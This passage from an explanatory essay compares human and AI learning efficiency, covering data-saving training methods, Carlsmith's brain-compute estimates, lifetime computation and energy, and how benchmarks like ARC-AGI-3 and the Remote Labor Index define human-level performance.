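Other methods give smaller savings. Xu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on copies with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised phrases. They estimate that adding these copies helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data, on top of strong weight decay.

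Models can also generate extra training text for themselves. The LessWrong essay describes a 2025 method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which finds pairs of related documents in the training text, trains a model to write one from the other, and then uses that model to write new documents. This teaches the model what related documents have in common, which ordinary pretraining largely ignores because it treats each document separately. In tests with up to a trillion training tokens, the method produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having twenty times as much original text. This doesn't mean it replaced 60% of the extra text, because the last few multiples add much less than the first.

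Another idea is to begin training with data that contains no language. In cellular-automata pretraining, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026, a model first learns to predict patterns on a grid where every cell changes according to its neighbours. Each sequence follows a different hidden rule, which the model has to work out from the earlier steps. Lee and colleagues reported that training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns before ordinary text reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token by up to about 6%, and worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text. This looked like a way to use little compute to give a model a prior for learning, much as evolution might have given people one.

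Stern and colleagues reproduced a gain of 5.4% with the original set-up, but it disappeared when they chose better random starting values for the numbers that represent each token. With the same total amount of computation, training only on natural text did at least as well as starting with the grids in nearly every test, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the grids once they moved on to text.

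One result does fit the idea of an inherited prior. When grid training was added to the normal budget, it still helped models that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those that trained on a billion. A general head start may matter most when a learner gets only about as much language as a child does. But the effect is tiny compared with the gap it would need to explain.

Training practice therefore accounts for a factor of perhaps 5 to 13 so far. This should not be multiplied by the factor of about 8 from model size, because Kim and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues already use models that are very large for their data. If the gap is a factor of a thousand, a saving of 13 leaves a factor of almost 80 unexplained. Larger savings are probably possible, since few researchers worked on the problem while text was plentiful. But most of the larger savings found so far come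 from using much more computation per word, and no one has shown that they hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

### Gwern's very large networks

Gwern proposes that people understand things well partly because they learn from little data. In this view, a network with plenty of data can most easily fit it by memorising facts and shortcuts, which work on most examples but fail on unusual ones. A far larger network trained in the right way on little data would have to learn more general rules. Gwern calls the proposal speculative.

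The main inspiration is an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on part of a table of simple arithmetic. The network soon memorises the answers it has seen but gets almost all the others wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to get those right too. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's parameters, makes this more likely. The usual explanation is that memorised answers need larger parameters than a general rule does, so the shrinking pushes the network away from memorisation.

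Gwern thinks a language model might make a similar leap with 10 to 100 trillion parameters and around 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. The learning rate would rise and fall in large cycles to push the network out of easy solutions, which Gwern calls "catapulting". The model would appear to be failing for most of its training.

If the brain gives up memory in return for general rules, that would help explain several puzzles. People forget most of what they read, while language models can often recite it. People with extraordinary memories sometimes have trouble with abstraction. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, but rarely fool a person. Children develop in spurts, with periods of strange mistakes. But Gwern put the hypothesis together with these puzzles in mind, so its fit with them isn't an independent test.

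To test this idea more directly, Gwern suggests training small models on arithmetic and setting aside the hardest 0.1% of problems. The main measure would be how quickly performance on those problems improves with more training. A catapulted model might do worse on average at first, but it will eventually overtake the others if it improves faster. Another test would be whether a small image classifier trained this way becomes hard to fool.

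The scaling law behind the objection to size describes networks trained in the normal way. Gwern predicts that a different kind of training would follow a different law, so the existing law is evidence neither for nor against this proposal.

Mandal and colleagues' system shares some features with Gwern's proposal, including an oversized model, heavy weight decay and a cyclical learning rate. Their success suggests that these help. But their model had 18 parameters for each training token, while Gwern's would have near a million at the largest size. Their gains also came largely from combining many copies of the model, and they don't report a sudden leap to better understanding.

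The computation could be feasible. One pass of a 100-trillion-parameter model through 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The difficulties are fitting such a large model into memory and knowing how many passes it would need. Not knowing the number of passes also makes the idea hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that a failed run was too small or stopped too soon.

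Byrnes thinks the popular picture of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent but wrong. The brain keeps learning throughout life and plans with a world model, and its circuits don't look like the layers of a language model. On this view, a language model as large as a brain would still lack much of what makes the brain efficient.

### A worked case: learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, which is at most 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. These are about 220,000 and 11 million times the teenager's distance.

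If the teenager's whole waking life counts as practice, sixteen years at sixteen hours a day comes to about 93,000 hours. Assuming the same average speed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 70 times as long, and Tesla's for about 3,600 times as long. Patel's estimate of a thousand to ten thousand times fits Tesla's road miles, but it fits Waymo's only with some of the billions of miles its system has driven in simulation. As with text, these totals measure the data the companies have used, which may be more than they needed. The companies also want their cars to handle dangerous situations that a new driver may never have faced.

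Evolution accounts for some of what a teenager learning to drive already knows. It gave people eyes suited to judging movement and a fear of being hurt, though it can't have prepared anyone for traffic lights. Because of that fear, a teenager doesn't have to crash to learn that crashing is bad, while engineers have to build that preference into a self-driving car or teach it with examples.

Network size may matter more for driving than for language, because the network has to fit in the car. According to the essay, Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has over 3,000 times as many synapses as that network would have parameters. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, a small network needs far more data than a large one to perform equally well, and its error can't fall below a certain level however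 many miles of data it trains on.

It is still unclear why no company trains a huge network on a few miles of driving and then trains a small one to imitate it. Kim and colleagues showed that a model trained to imitate eight others of the same size can keep most of their benefit, but nobody knows whether this would work if the large network were 3,000 times the size of the small one. If Gwern is right, the large network would be especially good at unusual situations, and engineers could shrink it after training. This approach hasn't been tried for driving.

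The ability to practise in an imagined world can't fully explain the teenager's advantage over the cars, because both companies already use world models. Waymo trains its driving system in a simulator that generates realistic camera and laser-scanner data, and Tesla has built a simulator from its customers' videos.

Byrnes and the essay's writer disagree about what is missing. Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data. But Byrnes says that no existing general learning program could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, even after the equivalent of eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

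The writer replies that it might not be easier, because the resulting network could be too large for a car. EfficientZero V2 learned Atari games from two hours of play, and the writer gives a 60% chance that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. The writer concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially for building world models that help a system learn new things as it goes.

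Even if the writer is right about EfficientZero V2, the program wouldn't fully meet Byrnes's challenge. Two years at sixteen hours a day is nearly 12,000 hours of driving, which is much less than the teenager's total experience of life but about 400 times as much driving practice. The program would have learned from less data overall, but it wouldn't have shown that it could apply general experience to a new skill as a teenager does.

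Byrnes's argument is also inconclusive, because the absence of such a program could mean either that nobody knows how to build one or that it would cost too much and companies had a cheaper option. An experiment in a data centre, where the network could be much larger than one that runs on a car's computer, could help separate these possibilities. If a very large network with broad experience learned to drive in a simulator after 30 hours of practice, the limits of the car's computer would explain much of the gap in data. If it failed at every size researchers could afford, Byrnes's view that a learning method is missing would become more likely.

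## How the brain's computation and energy compare with AI training

A person learns from far less text than a language model does, but the brain may do much more computation for each word. Checking this requires an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. The published estimates collected in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

### Why the brain has no agreed figure

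Brain cells don't do arithmetic on stored numbers, so nobody can count the brain's operations the way we count a chip's. Researchers instead estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do something the brain does, and the estimate depends heavily on which brain function they choose.

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from this choice. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if the simulation models cells sending spikes to each other, 10²² if it includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ if it includes their chemistry. Eric Drexler compared narrow AI tasks with similar tasks in the brain and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. These figures can all be right, because simulating how a system works inside can take far more computation than doing its job. A reader's comment under AI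 Impacts' page gives the example of simulating a few large molecules and the few thousand around them, which takes a powerful computer even though those molecules do no more useful computation than a simple processor from the 1970s.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

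*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his longer report, explains the word "match" with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river that already has a steel one. They can work out a number of bricks that would do the same job, though a cleverer design might need fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to. Similarly, a computer that matches the brain could work quite differently inside, and it might need less computation than the estimates. The estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, though in practice these often limit AI systems more than arithmetic does.

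### Carlsmith's four methods

**Copying the mechanisms.** Carlsmith relies most on a method that models how brain cells signal to each other and ignores whatever else happens inside them. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. A simple model of one signal's effect takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the reality is more complicated:

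10¹³ × 1 to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

This comes to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper figure is enough to run a more detailed model of a neuron than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider necessary. The range also has to cover learning, such as lasting changes at synapses, and other kinds of signalling. Carlsmith doubts that these add much, because many of the changes are slow and the other signals are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

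The method could be badly wrong if the discarded details matter. Scaling up one deep neural network built to imitate a single neuron would give about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch, so a good program might need much less computation. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

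**Scaling up from a region.** Another approach starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different light levels and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would put the whole brain between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

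Image recognition gives a third starting point. A network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, matching people's accuracy would take a hundred times more, and the brain uses only 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity for the task:

10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

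10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls the two adjustments "very made-up", and other reasonable choices give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

**Energy limits.** Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

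A computer with the same power supply could therefore perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the kind of multiplier circuit in use when Carlsmith wrote. In theory, a system can compute a great deal while erasing very little, so these figures don't strictly limit how much computation matching the brain could require. Several of the experts were nonetheless confident that it requires far less.

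**Communication.** The last method compares how much information moves within brains and computers. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain does no better on this measure than a V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. If the brain also computes no better than a V100, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough to match it. AI Impacts treated each signal crossing a synapse as a step through a network. It then used the number of FLOP/s that supercomputers have for each such step per second to estimate about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith checked neither estimate, and they differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

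| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Copying the mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from Moravec's estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | below about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | from under 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance. He considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Neuroscientists have no consensus, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

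In 2020, ten V100 chips could perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 400 times as many. Neither came close to doing what a person can do, because nobody had the software. In machine learning, producing the software means training a model, which takes far more computation than running the finished system.

### Computation over a lifetime

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's central figure, a brain that has been working for that long has performed

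10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

With the plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total is between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. This includes sleep. It also includes learning, since the FLOP/s figure is supposed to cover the changes at synapses that store experience.

AI developers usually keep secret how much computation they use for training. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that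 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100 times as much computation as the central estimate for the brain, 10,000 times as much as the low estimate, and the same amount as the high estimate. So it is quite possible that some frontier models take no more computation to train than a person's brain performs while growing up and learning a profession. But the models train on far more text than a person takes in, about a thousand times as much even by the most generous comparison.

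The total computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid algorithmic progress, or better training methods that get more out of each operation.

### Computation per word

An AI model's training exceeds a person's learning by much more in the amount of text than in computation. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on 30 trillion tokens learns from about 23 trillion words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 370 million words in 32 years. The model is trained on about 60,000 times as many words, but with only 100 times as much computation as the brain uses over those 32 years, so the brain uses about 600 times as much computation per word.

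At this rate a person encounters one word every 2.7 seconds on average, counting sleep. The brain can do 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in that time, while the model uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per word.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Model's total, compared with the brain's | Brain's computation per word, compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000 times | 6 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 times | 600 times |
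| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | equal | 60,000 times |

The brain uses more computation per word than AI training does across Carlsmith's entire plausible range. It would use less only if it ran below about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of the range from Moravec's retina estimate.

On this evidence, the brain learns from much less data than developers have used to train language models, but it uses much more computation per word. This fits the experiments in the previous section, where most of the reduction in data came from using more computation. Mandal and colleagues' system, for example, used at least 10¹³ FLOP for each token in its corpus. That is three times as much as the model above used, but only about a two-hundredth of what the brain uses per word at the central estimate. Gwern's proposed network of 100 trillion parameters would match the brain's computation per word after three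 or four passes through its text.

More computation per word wouldn't necessarily make a model learn like a person. The scaling law suggests that a larger network isn't enough with current training methods. The brain might need its extra computation for a better way of learning, or that computation might have little to do with language.

The second possibility is a real weakness in the comparison, which attributes all of the brain's computation to processing words. Most of that computation goes into other things, such as seeing, moving and keeping track of other people. If what a person sees is also counted, at Gwern's rate of 250 tokens a second, the brain uses about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per token, only about twice as much as the model. On that count, the brain's lower total comes almost entirely from processing fewer tokens. Which count is better depends on how much a child's experience of the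 world contributes to understanding language, and the evidence from people born blind suggests that a person can understand language without most of the visual experience.

The calculation may also overstate the model's computation per word, because it divides all of the training computation by the text in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pretraining once took 90–99% of the total, but that later stages can now use significant computation. If half of the 10²⁶ FLOP went into reinforcement learning, the model used only half as much on each word of its corpus, and the ratio of the brain's computation per word to the model's would double to about 1,200.

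### Energy

The brain's power use is much better known than its FLOP/s. Twenty watts for twenty years comes to

0.02 kW × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kWh

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 310 million kWh of electricity to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is enough to run about 88,000 human brains from birth to age twenty.

But a brain can't live without a body. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended AI's energy use by saying that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human, as Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 97 watts, or 17,000 kWh over twenty years. Grok 4's training still used 18,000 times as much. One could also count all the electricity that the child's family uses at home. Adolf (2026),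 in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, puts a German household's consumption at 3,000 to 3,500 kWh a year. Adding twenty years of that to the food energy lowers the ratio to roughly 4,000. Altman is right that raising a person takes much more energy than running a brain, but this closes only a small part of the gap.

It is less clear whether the brain uses less energy per operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip developers have used since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If doing the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs 35 times as many operations per joule as the chip. If it takes only 10¹³, the chip performs about three times as many operations per joule as the brain, and AI systems use more energy because they need more operations.

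Running a trained model can take little energy. Adolf collects three estimates of the electricity used for an ordinary chatbot answer: 0.34 watt-hours from Altman, 0.24 from Google and about 0.3 from Epoch AI. A brain uses 0.3 watt-hours in 54 seconds. For an answer that would take someone ten minutes to write, the model uses less energy than the writer's brain, and far less than the writer's whole body.

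Harder tasks can reverse this. ARC Prize calculated that a person's brain uses 0.03 kWh during its 90-minute test of unfamiliar games. At the 20 cents per kWh that ARC Prize assumed, that much electricity would cost about 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, roughly half a million times as much, but that price also covers chips, staff and profit. If electricity at the same rate made up only 1% of the price, Astra would still have used about 5,000 times as much energy as a player's brain.

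The world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026). The brains of eight billion people draw about 160 gigawatts.

### Sharing the cost among copies

So far, these comparisons have set all the compute and energy used to train a model against what one person uses while growing up. But a developer can copy a trained model onto as many machines as it can afford, while every person has to learn afresh. With 100 copies at work, each copy's share of 10²⁶ FLOP is no larger than the central estimate for one brain over 32 years. Matching a person's energy use takes more copies because the chips use so much energy. Grok 4 would need 88,000 copies to bring each copy's share of the training energy down to what a brain uses in twenty years, or 18,000 to match the energy in the food a person eats over that time.

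One can also spread the training energy over the model's answers. Grok 4's training used as much electricity as about a trillion ordinary chatbot answers at 0.3 watt-hours each. If people ask it a trillion questions before xAI retires it, training doubles the energy used per answer. If they ask only ten billion, training uses a hundred times as much energy as answering.

Someone who wants to know whether AI is a cheap way to get work done should share the training cost this way and include the experiments and failed runs that came before the final one. But sharing the cost doesn't make the training method more efficient, because training the model takes the same amount of data and computation however many copies are used afterward.

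Sharing also helps only when many users need the same thing. A hospital that wants a model to learn its own procedures, or a laboratory working on a problem nobody else has, can't divide the cost of that extra learning among millions of customers. The general training is already done, but the model has to learn the new skill with whatever data and computation that one user can supply.

A comparison that counts the computation and energy of evolution on the human side should also divide them among everyone alive, since everyone inherits the results, just as every copy of a model inherits its training.

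## Which people and which tasks count as human level

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the benchmark scored AI systems against the second-best of ten first-time players. By the time GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline in September, ARC Prize had changed that baseline to the median of the people who finished each level. Both are reasonable definitions of "human level", but the same AI can fail one and pass the other.

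### How ARC Prize chose its human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline depended too much on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and a wrong guess made the lowest action count impossible to achieve. If the second-best player guessed right, everyone who guessed wrong lost points however well they played afterwards.

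When an even number of people finish a level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the slower of the two middle finishers as the baseline. With four finishers, the baseline is third place. With two or three, it is second place, as under the old rule, so the change affects only levels that at least four people finished.

ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. In one public game, only 2 of 14 players finished, while in another all 10 did. Across the 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games used for official scores are harder.

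The threshold of two is quite easy to reach by chance. If only one person in ten is able to finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

The ARC Prize Foundation also excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort and didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer. Both decisions are sensible, but they probably make the reported completion rate higher than it would be among everyone who played.

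momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing a method to get the desired result. From the published graphs, momom2 estimates that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The accusation seems too strong, because ARC Prize says openly what its 100% means, and it is useful to know that untrained people can solve every game. But many readers will take the figure to mean that a typical person scores 100%.

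The same confusion arose with ARC-AGI-2. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the average person scored 60%, although every task had been solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says its author knows of no one who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose ten people try one level. Six finish, taking 20, 24, 30, 36, 50 and 60 actions, and four never finish. An AI finishes in 32 actions.

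| Baseline | Actions | AI's score for the level | Does the AI match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best player | 20 | 39% | No |
| Second-best player (original rule) | 24 | 56% | No |
| Median finisher (current rule) | 36 | 115%, the maximum | Yes |
| Median of all ten, ranking non-finishers last | 60 | 115%, the maximum | Yes |

The AI did better than seven of the ten people but falls short of the first two baselines. The ten people would average only 53% under the current rule and 35% under the original rule, which capped each level at 100%.

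Astra's result probably doesn't depend on the change. On average, Astra used about half as many actions as the median finisher, so it would likely have done well against the second-best player too.

### Other choices behind a baseline

Whether people get to practise can matter as much as which people are tested. ARC Prize allows one attempt at each game, which shows how a player handles something new. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, people and models play a little-known board game ten times. The better of their last two scores counts, so the result also reflects how much they gained from practice.

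Models did badly on this test at first because they hardly improved from one game to the next. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was reaching five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting when it had ten games instead of two. Since Astra's release, the best models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the top person.

Epoch AI recruited its 15 players through the designers' personal and professional networks, so the players may be better at games like these than the general public. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. They had more reason to do well than ARC Prize's testers, who earned extra only for finishing games.

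Epoch AI later banned a card that Astra had found and used to avoid much of the planning the game normally requires. The best human player had used the card too. The human scores date from before the ban, so unless Epoch AI adjusts them, models that can't use the card are being compared with people who could.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, sets a much higher standard. Its designers recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each researcher to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two researchers attempt each task, and the better result becomes the baseline.

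A baseline set by the best of several experts' attempts is harder to beat than one set by a single expert. If an AI and *k* experts are all equally good, each has the same chance of coming first, so the AI would beat the baseline on only 1/(*k* + 1) of tasks, or a third with two experts.

The result also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. *TasteVal* gives the researchers and the AI systems the same time and computing budget. It also gives them the same coding model, so the test compares their ideas rather than their programming. But the researchers can't ask an AI for help designing experiments. If the aim is to predict what happens when a laboratory replaces a researcher with an AI, a fairer comparison might be with a researcher who uses AI as researchers now normally do.

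Careless testing of people usually makes AI look better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report how much time people had, what resources they could use and how the testers motivated them. If people don't try hard or lack tools they would normally use, the human baseline will be too low, and a model may seem more dangerous than it is.

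### What different definitions of AGI require

Anyone who defines AGI as human-level ability has to choose which people and which tasks to use for the comparison. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that ranks systems by performance and breadth. A Competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. An Expert reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a Virtuoso reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

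Morris and colleagues count people as "skilled" if they can do the task at all, so they would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes with the task, so a Competent AGI would have to match the median lawyer at law and the median programmer at programming. No single person can do that across most fields, which makes this "human level" much broader than any one person's abilities.

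Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks to include or what share a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%. They leave open whether the people being compared may use tools, but for self-driving cars they would prefer to compare the car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. They rated the leading language models of 2023 as Emerging, one level below Competent.

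*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues allow only two, narrow and general. A system that can do most office work but can't teach a class or plan a holiday fits neither category well.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests designed for people to measure ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results.

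| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% score is weak evidence about today's frontier models. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably score lower.

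*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail this definition because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper praises the definition for specifying the comparison group but notes that it doesn't say whether a system may rely on someone to prompt it for each task.

Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. It lists ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each. The researchers haven't yet scored any systems, because good private tests are missing for several faculties.

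On specialised tasks, this group is much easier to beat than skilled adults. A system that reads chest X-rays better than half of all school-leavers could still be useless to a hospital. But being above the median on all ten faculties is hard, and the share of people who manage it is well below half. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰). The true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

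ARC Prize's definition of AGI is the only one here that requires a system to learn as efficiently as people do. Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills essential but don't limit how much data a system may use to learn them.

| Definition | People | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Adults who have the skill in question | Performing below the median on too many tasks |
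| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | A significant gap in any of the ten abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with at least secondary education | Scoring below the median on any of the ten faculties |
| ARC Prize | Anyone who can learn the skill | Needing more experience than a person to learn it |

A model might draft contracts better than 90% of lawyers, but only after training on millions of contracts, and it might remember nothing about a client the next day. Morris and colleagues would rate it Expert at drafting. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it zero for storing memories, and ARC Prize would object that it needed so many contracts to learn the skill.

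Researchers disagree about what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard feeding a model long documents, or letting it search a database, as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Opus 5.5 improved at Epoch AI's board game largely by keeping notes, so whether it can learn over time depends partly on whether those notes count as memory.

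### Paid work, forecasting and long tasks

These definitions are hard to apply, so people often judge AI by narrower tests that are closer to real work. The results in 2026 were very uneven.

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid freelance work AI can do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, its designers collected 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. Evaluators compare each AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

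The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 by then, so a system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people and still fail at most freelance jobs.

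An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score between 50% and 100% on this index, depending on how often the evaluators saw a tie. If two equally good professionals did every project, each would produce work at least as good as the other's at least half the time. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is below that range, but closer to human level than it would be if parity meant scoring 100%. Since the projects come from hundreds of freelancers with different skills, one person who attempted all 240 would probably do worse than Fable 5.2.

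AI has come closer to matching experts at forecasting. Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Anyone can enter the Cup, so the human entrants are people who enjoy forecasting enough to take part. The top places in a single contest depend partly on luck.

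Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate Metaculus comparison with selected people. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points. Combining forecasts makes a team more accurate than its average member, because individual errors partly cancel. Both sides had this advantage, so the tie doesn't show that one AI system can match ten professionals.

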